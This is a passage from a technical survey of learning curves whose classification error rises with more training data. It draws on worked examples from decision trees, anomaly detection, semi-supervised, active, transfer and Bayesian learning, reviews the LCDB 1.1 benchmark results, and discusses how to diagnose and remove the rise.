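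Much of this was already in the original paper. It noted that a learner free to choose any scores could penalize all mistakes equally by giving every example the same low confidence, and that boosters with a different kind of model were already known to tolerate the noise. The failure needs both the loss and the model class, and the dispute is mostly about which to blame. Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner sees the whole domain, so their result doesn't show how many examples the richer classes need.

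### Noise that varies between examples

Under Massart noise, each input x has its own flipping probability η(x), which can be anything up to a limit η below one half. The likelier label is still always the one that the true linear classifier assigns, so that classifier is also the Bayes classifier. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that for any decreasing convex loss there is a distribution of this kind, with every input at least γ from the true boundary, on which the surrogate optimum has an error rate of

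min(η/(8γ), 1/2).

With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, that is 0.125. At γ = 0.0025 it reaches 0.5, even though no label is wrong more than 1% of the time.

The same paper shows that a convex loss does work when all labels flip at the same known rate and the inputs keep a distance from the boundary. This doesn't contradict Long and Servedio, because the loss in question can go below zero. It charges (1 − λ)|w·x| for a mistake and gives back λ|w·x| for a correct prediction. The expected loss at an input is therefore

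(error at x − λ) · |w·x|.

If every label flips with probability λ, correct decisions have zero expected loss and wrong ones have positive expected loss, so no w does better than the true classifier. If some labels flip less often than λ, correct decisions on those examples have negative expected loss. A fit can then lower its loss by giving these less noisy examples large scores, even while misclassifying others. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) found a similar contrast for averaging yx, which works under uniform noise but has a much larger excess error under Massart noise.

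Diakonikolas and colleagues get around this by solving a series of convex problems. Each fit is reliable only where |w·x| is large, so the algorithm keeps its decisions there, sets those inputs aside and fits again to the rest. The final classifier is a list of linear rules, one for each region. Its error rate is at most η plus a small term that more data and computation can reduce, which can still be well above OPT if most labels flip at a rate below η. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) also uses a series of convex losses. It reweights the examples with a fixed vector v in place of w, which keeps each problem convex while bringing the loss closer to the error count. The number of examples it needs is close to the minimum thought possible for an efficient algorithm.

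## Which other learners and settings show the same rise?

Researchers have also reported error that rises with more training data in decision trees, anomaly detectors and Bayesian models, and in learners that receive unlabelled data, specially chosen data or data from other sources. Viering and Loog discuss many of these cases under the heading of dipping. Some cases combine a misspecified model with a mismatched objective, but in others the error rises for a different reason, and in a few it later falls again.

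### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an example by testing one feature at a time. C4.5, a widely used algorithm, grows its trees greedily. At each step it selects the test that looks most informative about the label, without checking which later tests that choice would make useful. Frey and Fisher (1999), in *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law*, trained C4.5 on samples of different sizes from public datasets and fitted a power law to the results, under which the error keeps falling by smaller and smaller amounts.

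Viering and Loog report that Frey and Fisher saw test error rise with more training examples on an artificial parity problem. All features in this problem are binary, and the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. Frey and Fisher attributed the rise to the greedy search.

A decision tree that splits on every feature can represent parity exactly, so the model class is not misspecified. Greedy search does poorly because no single feature, taken alone, helps predict the label. This explains why the error is high, but for the error to rise with more data there must be another cause, such as a rule for when to stop splitting.

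Dipping can occur in a greedy decision-tree learner with two binary features, when all four combinations are equally common and the label is positive when the features differ. A simplified version of the learner splits on a feature only if the estimated information gain is at least 0.01 bits. In a small sample, chance imbalances usually raise one feature's estimated gain above that threshold. After that split, the other feature determines the label, so the tree classifies perfectly. In a large sample the imbalances average out, so the learner makes no split and predicts one label everywhere. Its expected error is about 0.10 after 10 examples, 0.40 after 200 and 0.50 after 1,000. The error rises even though the learner's class contains the perfect tree, because the splitting criterion rejects the first split needed to reach it.

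A rise in error on parity data can also come from the choice of test examples. Changing one feature always flips the label, so a learner that labels an unseen input like its neighbours tends to get it wrong. With two binary features, a fully grown tree that has seen three of the four combinations always misclassifies the fourth. Error on a test set that excludes all inputs seen in training can therefore climb towards 100% while the error rate over all inputs falls to zero, which would not be dipping.

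There is little evidence from real data. In *Best-Fit Learning Curve Model for the C4.5 Algorithm*, Brumen, Rozman and colleagues (2014) ran a version of C4.5 on 121 datasets, starting with 50 examples and adding ten at a time. They show one rising error curve, from a census dataset. They also dropped 35 datasets because four candidate formulas did not fit the curves well enough, and Viering and Loog suggest that similar rises may explain many of these poor fits.

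A poor fit is weak evidence of a rise, though. Brumen and colleagues limited the formulas' parameters on the assumption that error falls, so a level curve would fit badly too. Each curve also comes from a single random ordering of the data, which may have affected even the census curve. The experiment does not separate the effect of the tree model from that of the greedy search.

### Anomalies in the training data

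An anomaly detector ranks examples by how unusual they look, typically without learning from labels. The simplest nearest-neighbour detector scores an example by its distance to the closest training example. A common measure of such a ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal example, with ties counting half.

On seven of eight datasets, three nearest-neighbour detectors did best with a sample smaller than the largest one tried. Their learning curves are called "gravity-defying" because the AUC can fall as the sample grows. Viering and Loog include these detectors among the cases of dipping.

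Contamination is one cause, and a made-up example isolates it. Normal examples sit at 0 or at 10, equally often, and 1% of examples are anomalies at 5. If the training sample contains both normal locations and no anomaly, the ranking is perfect. If it contains an anomaly, every later anomaly has a distance of zero and looks normal. The expected ranking error, 1 − AUC, after n training examples is

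½ (1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.495ⁿ + 0.505ⁿ).

The error falls from 0.505 at n = 1 to 0.042 at n = 7, then rises to 0.32 at n = 100 and approaches 0.5. As in the invented market, a small sample probably misses the rare examples that raise the error. Exact repeats are uncommon in real measurements, so the limit depends on how tightly the anomalies cluster.

The objective is clearly mismatched here, since the detector does not optimise the AUC. Misspecification is harder to define for a method without a fixed model class. The nearest equivalent is the false assumption that every training example is normal. Without anomalies in the training sample, the ranking error in this example would be 0.5ⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

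Viering and Loog also cite nearest-neighbour classifiers in ordinary supervised learning whose AUC deteriorated with more data.

### Noise that changes from one observation to the next

Least squares can lose accuracy with more data even when its equation is correct. Meng, in *I got more data, my model is more refined*, presents an example from joint work with Xie. Each observation follows Y = βX + noise, where the standard deviation of the noise equals X. The inputs arrive in the order 1/100, 1/99, 1/98 and so on up to 1, and the task is to estimate β:

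| Observations | Variance of the least-squares estimate | Variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 | 0.0214 | 0.0156 |
| All 100 | 0.4049 | 0.0100 |

Every ratio Y/X measures β with the same precision, so the best estimate is their plain average, which maximum likelihood computes when the noise model is correct. Least squares instead weights each ratio by X², which gives the last observation 61% of the total weight. Least squares on all 100 observations is therefore about as precise as a plain average of two and a half ratios.

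Viering and Loog call this a dipping curve, but it doesn't meet the definition used for classifiers, because the observations are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rise depends on their order. Meng points out that when data are independent and identically distributed, estimators of this kind gain no such advantage from a random subset. The rise is also temporary if ordinary data follow. After 45 more observations at X = 1, the variance of the least-squares estimate would fall back below 0.0214.

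The example resembles dipping in one respect. The fitting method gives some observations too much influence, so discarding them can help. Meng explains that when the ideal weights vary widely, setting the small ones to zero comes closer to the ideal than weighting all observations equally.

### Unlabelled examples

Labelling data often takes much more work than collecting it, so many methods learn from both labelled and unlabelled examples. A generative classifier can easily use both because it models the joint probability p(x, y | θ) of an input x and its label y, with parameters θ. A labelled example contributes ln p(x, y | θ) to the log-likelihood, and an unlabelled one contributes ln p(x | θ), where p(x | θ) is the sum of p(x, y | θ) over the possible labels.

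Fabio Cozman, Ira Cohen and Marcelo Cirelo worked out in 2003 where such a fit ends up. If a share λ of the examples carries labels, maximum likelihood approaches the θ that maximises

λ E[ln p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − λ) E[ln p(x | θ)].

The limit is the labelled optimum when λ = 1 and moves towards the unlabelled optimum as λ shrinks. If the model is correct, the true θ maximises both terms, so unlabelled data only reduce the scatter of the estimates. If the model is wrong, the two optima can differ, and the θ that best describes the inputs may predict labels poorly.

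A small case with made-up numbers shows the size of the effect. There are three yes-or-no features, w, u and v, and both labels are equally common. In truth w matches the label 90% of the time. The feature u is a coin toss unrelated to the label, and v matches u 90% of the time. The learner has only two models to choose from:

- Model A assumes that w matches the label 90% of the time and that u and v are separate coin tosses.
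- Model B assumes that u and v each match the label 90% of the time and that w is a coin toss.

A classifier based on A has an error rate of 0.10. One based on B has an error rate of 0.50, because u and v have nothing to do with the label. The average log-likelihoods are:

| | Per labelled example | Per unlabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2.40 | −2.08 |
| Model B | −3.79 | −1.74 |

Each labelled example favours A by 1.39 on average. Each unlabelled example favours B by 0.34, because B accounts for the fact that u and v tend to agree. B therefore wins in the limit if fewer than about 20% of the examples carry labels. With 100 labelled examples, the expected error grows roughly as follows:

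| Unlabelled examples added | Expected error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.46 |
| 600 | 0.50 |

With only two models, the limit jumps from one to the other, whereas with continuous parameters it can move gradually. Both ingredients of dipping are present, since neither model is true and the likelihood of the inputs is a poor proxy for accuracy on the labels. Labelled data alone would cause no dip here, because the model that fits labelled data best also has the lowest error. More unlabelled data can therefore raise a learner's error even when more labelled data would not.

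Adding unlabelled data can also raise the error through peaking, even without a false model. Krijthe and Loog (2016), in *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, studied a least-squares classifier that uses unlabelled inputs only to improve its estimate of how the features vary together. In one simulation, each of the two classes had a bell-shaped distribution in 50 dimensions and ten labelled examples. As unlabelled examples were added, the error rose faster than it does with added labelled examples, and it fell more slowly after the peak. This is because unlabelled examples don't improve the classifier's estimate of the class averages.

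Error does not always recover fully after this kind of peak. Krijthe and Loog also simulated an infinite supply of unlabelled data. When the two classes were far apart, the classifier was typically still worse than one that ignored the unlabelled examples. Eventual improvement also looked unlikely on most of eight benchmark datasets. A lasting rise in error as unlabelled data is added does not prove that the model is misspecified, because with a fixed number of labels, the fitted classifier doesn't have to approach the best one in its model class.

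### Examples that the learner chooses

In active learning, the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Viering and Loog note that its learning curves regularly dip, with the error lowest when only some of the available examples are labelled and higher once all of them are.

The three points at −1, 1 and 26 show how this can happen. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 examples in the original proportions. The learner fits a line by squared loss, starts with one example at −1 and one at 1, and always selects the unlabeled example closest to its threshold for labeling. The threshold starts at 0 and stays there while the learner selects near examples, since the line f(x) = x fits all examples at −1 and 1 exactly. The learner selects a far example only after it has used all 950 near ones, so its error is zero until then. Training on the full pool raises the error to 0.45.

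Choosing training examples near the decision boundary keeps distant ones out of the fit. Viering and Loog say they cannot rule out that active learners owe their advantage to an objective that better matches the evaluation measure. If so, they say, selecting a subset this way may help even when every label is available.

Selecting the training inputs can also increase error, because the chosen inputs no longer resemble those on which the model will be used. For estimating a straight line with constant noise, the most informative inputs are at the two ends of the range. Suppose the true curve is 1 + 2x − 0.5x² and new inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line has a mean squared error of 0.022, excluding noise. A line fitted to unlimited data at −1 and 1 alone has an error of 0.133, six times as much.

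Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, examine this problem for Bayesian experimental design, which picks the inputs expected to reveal most about the parameters. Write f* for the truth, f̄ for the best function in the model class and f̂ for the fitted one. The mean squared error of f̂ over new inputs is the sum of three terms:

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

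The first term is the error from misspecification, which more data cannot reduce. The second term measures how far the fit is from the best function in the class. The last term is positive when the fit errs in the same direction as the model class, which increases the total error, and negative when the two errors offset each other. Even then, the total cannot fall below the first term as long as f̂ belongs to the class.

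Tang and colleagues fitted a line to the curve above and also tested models of sound sources and of drug concentrations in the blood. In the sound experiment with a misspecified model, the standard design's error rose slightly as it collected more data, even though the inputs it chose were becoming more representative. The researchers suspect the design kept choosing inputs that amplified the error. A selection rule that also favours representative and offsetting inputs did better in all three experiments.

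The study measures squared error in regression. If the model were trained by squared error on random inputs, it would approach f̄ and so would not dip. Choosing the inputs creates the mismatch because it changes which model fits the training data best.

### Data from another task

Transfer learning supplements scarce data from a target task with plentiful data from a related source task. When the source data make the result worse, researchers call this negative transfer. Viering and Loog interpret it as dipping too, with the mismatch arising because the model is trained on both tasks but tested only on the target.

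The simplest case is the estimation of an average. Suppose that there are ten target measurements with variance 1, and that source measurements have the same variance but an average 0.5 higher. If the learner pools m source measurements with the ten target ones, the expected squared error is

1/(m + 10) + 0.25 · (m/(m + 10))².

The part on the left comes from scatter, and the part on the right comes from the difference between the tasks. The error falls from 0.100 with no source data to 0.090 with three source measurements. It then rises to 0.113 with ten and 0.216 with a hundred, and approaches 0.25 as more are added.

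Pooling the data treats two averages as one, so the model is misspecified. As in the unlabelled case, adding more of one kind of data, here source examples, increases the weight on the wrong goal, and fitting the source soon makes up almost all of the objective. More target data would undo the harm by shrinking the source's share of the total. Whether the curve rises permanently therefore depends on whether the horizontal axis counts source or target examples.

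### Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it as data arrive. Its predictions can get worse even when the correct model is among its candidates. Loog and Viering describe an example by Peter Grünwald and Wojciech Kotłowski in which the learner predicts tosses of a fair coin from a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. Before any toss, it gives heads a probability of 1/2, which is correct. After one toss, the probability moves to 1/3 or 2/3. The expected log-loss rises from 0.693 to 0.752 after one toss and 0.765 after two, then falls back towards 0.693. The loss rises because the initial prediction happened to be right, so this example involves neither misspecification nor dipping.

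Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a much broader rise in 2017 with a misspecified model. In the design that Loog and Viering describe, a fair coin flip determines whether each example comes from a linear model that the learner considers possible or appears at one fixed location with no noise. The learner wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere, although its model includes the correct regression function.

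The squared error climbs to a wide peak before it comes down. Grünwald and van Ommen ruled out numerical approximation as the cause and concluded that Bayes' rule itself performs badly under this misspecification. Their remedy, safe Bayes, raises the likelihood to a power so that each example counts for less. A separate, non-Bayesian procedure chooses the power. In their experiments this reduced the peak. Since the error recovers even with the ordinary rule, this isn't dipping, but someone with limited data might never reach the recovery.

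In a 2007 paper, Grünwald and John Langford proved that a Bayesian classifier's error rate can stay well above that of the best rule in its class, however much data it gets. An example with made-up numbers shows why. The learner chooses among infinitely many yes-or-no rules. All of them are right on 60% of examples. On the other 40%, the hard ones, one good rule is wrong a quarter of the time, and each of the other rules guesses by a separate coin toss. The good rule therefore has an error rate of 0.10, and every other rule has an error rate of 0.20.

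After n examples, about 0.4n of them hard, a coin-toss rule has made no mistakes with probability 2^(−0.4n). Because the list contains infinitely many such rules, some always have made none, and the first of these is typically around number 2^(0.4n). If the prior probability of the kth rule decreases only slightly faster than 1/k, specifying that rule takes about 0.4n bits. Specifying the good rule takes almost no bits, but describing its mistakes takes about 0.469n. For large n, the lucky rules therefore have the higher posterior probability. They guess at random on new hard examples, so the classifier's error rate is 0.20.

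If the prior strongly favours the good rule, the error starts near 0.10, rises to about 0.20 and stays there. The model is misspecified because it assumes that a rule is equally likely to make a mistake on every example, whereas here all the mistakes occur on the hard ones. Unlike in the linear cases, the good rule has both the lowest expected surrogate loss (here, log-loss) and the lowest error rate of any rule in the class. The learner still never settles on it, because the class contains infinitely many rules and, as the data grows, new ones keep fitting it by chance.

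## How often does dipping occur on real data?

Most of the rises described so far come from invented distributions, and the reports on real data each cover only a few learners. For *LCDB 1.1* (NeurIPS 2025), Yan, Mohr and Viering trained 32 learners on 265 public classification datasets and tested the learning curves for dips. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, about 6% of the curves dip. A few learners produce most of these dips, and linear classifiers trained with hinge or logistic loss produce hardly any.

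### The database

LCDB, the Learning Curves Database, uses tabular datasets from OpenML, an online repository. The 72 curated datasets come from a benchmark that excludes datasets that are too easy or have other defects. The learners range from naive Bayes and nearest neighbours to recent systems such as CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and TabPFN v2, a neural network pretrained for small tables. All ran with their default settings.

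For each dataset, Yan and colleagues set aside 10% of the examples for testing and 10% of the rest for validation, which leaves 81% for training. Five outer splits with five inner splits each give 25 repeats. Within a repeat, the learner trains on 16 examples, then on 18, 20, 21, 23 and so on. Each training set contains the previous one, and the researchers measure the error on the same validation examples at each size. Each size is about 9% larger than the one before, compared with 41% in version 1.0 of the database, so the new curves have four times as many points. A dataset with 5,000 examples gets about 64 training sizes. The whole collection took 800,000 hours of processor time.

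### Testing for a dip

The test compares the error at the largest training size with the error at an earlier one:

1. Average the 25 validation errors at each training size.
2. Find the earlier size whose average is furthest below the average at the largest size.
3. In each repeat, subtract the error at the earlier size from the error at the largest size.
4. Apply a one-sided t-test to the 25 differences. It gives the probability of a rise at least this large if the true average difference were zero.
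5. Report a dip only if this probability is below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons.

The division in the last step, called the Bonferroni correction, is necessary because the second step picks the most extreme of many differences, some of which will be large by chance. With N training sizes there are N − 1 earlier ones to choose from, so the divisor for dips is presumably N − 1, although the paper gives the divisor only for other patterns. For 64 sizes, the probability must be below 0.0008, so the average rise must exceed about 3.6 standard errors.

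This is a demanding test, especially for rises that come from a minority of repeats. Suppose that the error jumps by the same amount in k of the 25 repeats and stays the same in the others, much as it does in the invented market when a far example enters the training set. The test statistic is then

t = 4.9 · √(k/(25 − k)),

whatever the size of the jump, and it exceeds 3.6 only if k is at least 9. If the error jumped by 50 percentage points in eight repeats, the average would rise by 16 points and the test would still not report a dip.

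### Six per cent of curves

How often curves dip depends somewhat on how the features are scaled. Min-max scaling makes each feature run from 0 to 1 on the training set, and standardisation gives it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Datasets | No scaling | Min-max | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 curated datasets | 6.1% | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| All 265 datasets | 6.9% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
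| Version 1.0 (196 datasets) | 4.6% | – | – |

If a true learning curve were completely flat, the test would wrongly report a dip up to 5% of the time. Yan and colleagues therefore treat only shares above 5% as significant, and the old database's share is below that.

Most true curves fall so steeply that chance almost never makes the largest training set look worse than a small one, so subtracting 5% from 6.1% would underestimate the share of curves that really dip. The database also includes a control, a "dummy" classifier that always predicts the most frequent training label and therefore cannot dip. The test reports dips for it on 2 of the 72 datasets (2.8%) and on 10 of the 265 (3.8%). Most of its curves are nearly flat, which is where false alarms are most likely, so learners that improve with data should cause fewer.

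The average rate of dipping depends heavily on which learners are included. A May 2025 preprint by Yan and colleagues reported a rate of 7.1% for the curated datasets without scaling. The conference version added four modern learners with only one dip among them, which lowered the rate to 6.1% even though the older learners' dips did not change.

Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA), which models each class as a bell curve with its own shape, matters even more. Yan and colleagues say they excluded it because several of its curves changed when they repeated the computation. But their figures for the individual learners average 6.1% only if QDA is included. Without it, the average is 5.2%.

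Of the 1,944 curves, 119 dip. The support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel accounts for 41 of them, QDA for 22 and Gaussian naive Bayes for 14. Across the other 24 learners, 2.4% of curves dip.

### The learners that dip

On the curated datasets, one dataset corresponds to 1.4%.

| Learner | 72 datasets, no scaling | 72, min-max | 72, standardisation | 265, no scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 56.9% | 56.9% | 54.2% | 46.4% |
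| QDA | 30.6% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 19.4% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 11.1% | 19.4% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.3% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Nearest centroid | 5.6% | 19.4% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Ridge classifier (squared loss) | 4.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
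| Logistic regression | 0% | 2.8% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CatBoost | 0% | – | – | 0.4% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The sigmoid kernel measures the similarity of two inputs with an S-shaped function of their dot product. The linear support vector machine also minimises hinge loss but rarely dips, so hinge loss alone can't explain the result. Unlike the linear kernel, the sigmoid kernel can make the training problem non-convex, and the optimiser may then stop at a poor solution.

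On the curated datasets, the test detects dipping so rarely for the linear support vector machine, logistic regression and the ridge classifier that false alarms could explain every case. Dipping is easiest to prove for these linear classifiers with convex losses. The low rates suggest that distributions like the invented market are uncommon among these datasets, or that their effect is too small for the test to detect.

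Naive Bayes meets both conditions for dipping. It assumes that features are independent within each class, which is almost never true, and it fits a probability model instead of minimizing classification errors. It dipped on 14 of 72 datasets, far more than the three or four that false alarms could explain.

Nearest centroid is another name for the nearest-mean classifier, which dipped on the three points at −1, 1 and 26. Loog and Duin had shown that it could dip on artificial data, but according to Yan and colleagues, nobody had seen it dip outside toy problems. It dips on 4 of the 72 datasets without scaling, which could be chance, and on 14 with min-max scaling.

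This increase may come from the scaling step, which takes the range of each feature from the training set. A larger training set is more likely to contain an extreme value. If a feature runs from 0 to 1 in a small sample and a value of 100 then turns up, scaling compresses the ordinary values into a hundredth of the range, and the feature almost stops affecting the distances. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

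Tree ensembles, CatBoost and TabPFN v2 hardly ever dip, though the results for TabPFN v2 are somewhat too favorable. It cannot handle more than 10,000 training examples, 500 features or 10 classes, so an eighth of its curves on the curated datasets are missing. Its designers also used some of the same datasets while developing it.

### A board game that defeats the ensembles

The main exception is OpenML dataset 41027, on which Yan and colleagues report "severe dipping" for ensemble methods. Each example is an endgame position from dou shou qi (jungle chess), a Chinese board game, with two pieces left, and the label is the outcome. Random forests and extra trees, a more heavily randomised variant, each dip on only one of the 72 curated datasets, presumably this one. Gradient boosting and CatBoost dip on none.

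Yan and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may lie in the structure of the data. If the table lists every position once, none of the validation positions appear in the training set. In an endgame, moving one piece one square can decide who arrives first, so neighbouring positions often have different outcomes. A learner that gives an unseen position the label of its closest training positions could then do worse as more data brings those positions closer, as in the parity problem. Random forests and extra trees work roughly this way, because by default their trees keep splitting until they fit the training data. Gradient boosting uses shallow trees by default, which average over larger regions.

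If this guess is right, the curve isn't a dip in the strict sense, because the error over all positions could still be falling.

### Curves that end too early

Dipping is defined by how the error behaves with unlimited data, but the test stops at the largest training set available. It therefore counts a curve as dipping whenever the curve ends significantly above an earlier point, even if the error is already falling again.

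A peak near the end of the curve can therefore be mistaken for a dip. This is a risk for linear discriminant analysis, since 37.5% of its curves on the curated datasets have a peak, typically where the number of training examples is close to the number of features. Truncated peaks may explain why it dips on 7.2% of all 265 datasets but on only 1.4% of the curated ones.

The test can also miss dips. Some would appear only with more data than the dataset contains, and the test cannot detect a rise that ends before the training set reaches 16 examples. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that longer curves could change the results, especially for dipping.

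### Causes that nobody has separated

A dip in the database does not prove that a surrogate loss led the learner away from the classifier with the lowest error. Yan and colleagues tested only the shape of the curves, and they write that the causes "remain unclear".

One comparison in the database bears on whether misspecification is a cause. Many datasets have categorical features, such as colour, which the usual preparation turns into several yes-or-no columns. An item marked yes for red must be marked no for blue, so the columns are not independent, although naive Bayes assumes they are. To avoid this false assumption, the database includes "mixed" versions of naive Bayes that treat each categorical feature as a single unit. The change made little difference. On the 265 datasets, the share of curves with a significant rise or a bend in the wrong direction fell from 24.9% to 21.5% for Gaussian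 naive Bayes, but rose slightly for the other three variants. The comparison is only weak evidence against misspecification as a cause, because the two versions are identical on datasets without categorical features, and both still assume that different features are independent.

Some odd shapes in learning curves come from the software. The multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, trains on small batches of examples, and at certain training sizes the last batch contains only one or a few examples. This disturbs training and creates a peak in the error at those sizes. Standardising the features removes these peaks and also reduces the perceptron's dips on the curated datasets from two to none.

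Default settings are another possible cause of the rises. A penalty strength or kernel width that suits 100 examples may be wrong for 10,000, and an analyst would normally adjust it. Yan and colleagues left tuning for later because it requires too much computation. They argue that the rises are relevant in practice because the software's community chose reasonable defaults. That is a fair argument for users who never tune, but it doesn't show how often a careful analyst would see dipping.

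### Why version 1.0 came to a different conclusion

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) concluded in *LCDB 1.0* that the large majority of curves were "largely, well-behaved", meaning that they fall steadily, with diminishing returns and no peaks. They tested 20 learners with default settings and unscaled features, with 25 repeats per training size.

Mohr and colleagues measured how badly a curve rises by its largest increase from one training size to the next. They found that large increases were rare, particularly after leaving out the smallest training sets. They did not test for dipping or check whether the increases were statistically significant.

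Yan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on version 1.0, call the conclusion premature. The older measure compares only neighbouring sizes, so it misses slow rises. If the error climbs by one percentage point at each of 20 successive sizes, the measure gives 1 point, although the total rise is 20. It also measures how large the rises are rather than how many curves have one. When they applied the newer tests to the old data, they found that 8.1% of the curves rise or bend the wrong way, compared with 14.9% of those for the curated datasets in the new database.

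For the 20 learners that appear in both versions, the average share of dips is 6.8% on the 265 datasets in version 1.1, against 4.6% in the old data, so the new learners are not the reason dips are more common in version 1.1. The remaining possible explanations are the additional datasets, the finer steps and the smaller number of missing curves. About 12% of the old curves are missing, and counting only those that exist would raise the old share to 5.2%.

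The two conclusions differ less than they seem to, since about 85% of the new curves also count as well-behaved. Mohr and colleagues were right about the typical curve, but the typical curve across all learners is a poor guide for an analyst who uses Gaussian naive Bayes.

### Follow-up work

Two later projects extend this kind of database, but neither repeats the test for dipping. Turan, Loog and Tax (2026), in *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, ran ten classifiers on ten datasets, with 1,000 repeats at every possible training size up to 70% of the data. About 94% of the distributions of results across repeats failed a standard test for normality. For the nearest-mean classifier with 100 training examples on one dataset, the accuracies form two separate clusters, as the error rates do in the invented market.

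Turan and colleagues consider 25 repeats too few to describe such distributions reliably. This matters for the dipping test because a t-test on a small sample assumes roughly normal differences, and a threshold of 0.0008 depends on the far tail of the distribution. However, the 94% figure overstates the problem, because the dipping test uses the average of 25 differences, which is closer to normal than a single result, and because 1,000 repeats make even harmless deviations from normality detectable.

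The t-test also assumes that the repeats in the database are independent, but they all draw on the same dataset, and any two of the largest training sets share at least about 80% of their examples. The differences therefore vary less than they would with fresh data, which makes a rise look more certain than it is, so the 5% level is approximate. Neither problem could plausibly explain 41 dips in 72 datasets.

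On tuning, das Neves Brito (2025) trained gradient boosting with 1,000 random settings on each of ten datasets for *Building an experimental learning curve database from many configurations*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University. The thesis compares the curves by eye, without statistical tests of their shape. Gradient boosting is also a poor choice for finding dips, since with default settings it dips on none of the 72 curated datasets. Tuning the sigmoid support vector machine, naive Bayes and nearest centroid would be more informative. The curves and predictions behind the existing figures have been public since October 2025 as *Learning Curves Database 1.1* (2025), so other groups can apply stricter tests without retraining the models.

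## How can the rise be diagnosed and removed, and at what price?

An analyst can check for a mismatch between the surrogate loss and the error rate by plotting both on held-out data against the training set size, n. With unlimited data, the fitted model has the lowest expected surrogate loss in its class, so no smaller sample can do better on that loss. If a mismatch causes a lasting rise in error, the surrogate loss ends at its minimum while the error ends above its own.

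### Two curves instead of one

For the invented market, with w fitted by squared loss, the two curves look like this:

| n | Expected squared loss on new data | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,910 | 0.428 |
| 11 | 2,085 | 0.378 |
| 51 | 1,034 | 0.463 |
| 101 | 596 | 0.552 |
| 201 | 213 | 0.640 |
| unlimited | 0.99 | 0.690 |

The squared loss starts so high because a single small move gives w = 1,000 or −1,000, and a far example then has a loss of about a million. The squared loss falls at every step, including those where the error rises.

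If both curves rise and stay up, the cause is probably something else. The optimiser may be stopping early on large samples, a setting may suit only small samples, or the held-out data may come from a different source. If both rise and then recover, the most likely cause is peaking when n is close to the number of inputs. But Loog and colleagues proved that linear models can get temporarily worse on the loss they are trained to minimise at any sample size, so a short joint rise is weak evidence of the cause. It also doesn't rule out a dip, because a curve can peak first and dip later.

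The held-out set has to contain the examples that most influence the fit. In the market, it needs about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of including a far one. Without one, the squared loss would rise along with the error, from 0.93 at n = 11 to 0.98 at n = 201, and the analyst would misdiagnose the cause.

The check also requires a learner that minimises a loss. Nearest-neighbour detectors and greedy decision trees have no second curve to plot.

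### Judging a learner by its own loss

Marco Loog, Jesse Krijthe and Are Jensen argue in *On Measuring and Quantifying Performance* that researchers should routinely report the surrogate loss on test data alongside the error rate. They write that, without strong assumptions, nobody can expect to minimise the error rate by minimising something else, so any general guarantee of improvement will probably have to concern the surrogate loss. They add that a model with a lower loss is better in the sense that its parameters are closer to those that unlimited labelled data would give.

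Their experiments used eight public datasets and learners that combine a few labelled examples with up to 2,048 unlabelled ones. One method adjusts the class averages to agree with the average of all the data. Its log-likelihood on test data improved in all 24 experiments, smoothly and clearly in nearly all of them, but its error rate became significantly worse in at least 3 of the 16 experiments with the nearest-mean classifier. The error rates alone would not have shown how regular the improvement in fit was. A common alternative, which trains on its own guessed labels, sometimes got worse on both measures.

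One objection is that users care about mistakes, not log-likelihood. Loog, Krijthe and Jensen reply that anyone who holds strictly to this view has to minimise mistakes directly and accept the computational difficulties. They add that the error rate is seldom what an application needs either, since a hospital, for example, may consider one kind of mistake much worse than another.

That reply justifies reporting the surrogate loss, but not using it to choose a classifier. In the market, a classifier closer to the surrogate optimum is closer to one that is wrong 69% of the time. Loog, Krijthe and Jensen don't propose dropping the error rate, and the diagnosis requires the curves for both the surrogate loss and the error rate.

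### Remedies on the threshold example

Once the two curves point to a mismatch, an analyst can change the model or the loss. The least-squares threshold example, with points at −1, 1 and 26, is small enough to work out the effect of each change on the limit:

| Change | Threshold with unlimited data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Penalty on the slope | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| Add an x² term | −0.04, and a second one at 27.04 | 0 |
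| Hinge loss | between −1 and 1 | 0 |
| Squared loss capped at 1, best fit | 0 | 0 |
| Squared loss capped at 1, searched from the least-squares fit | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| Count mistakes | between −1 and 1 | 0 |

Penalizing large coefficients, the usual first remedy, does not remove the rise here because it flattens the least-squares line without moving the point where the line crosses zero. The classes are equally common, so that point is always the average input, 1.25.

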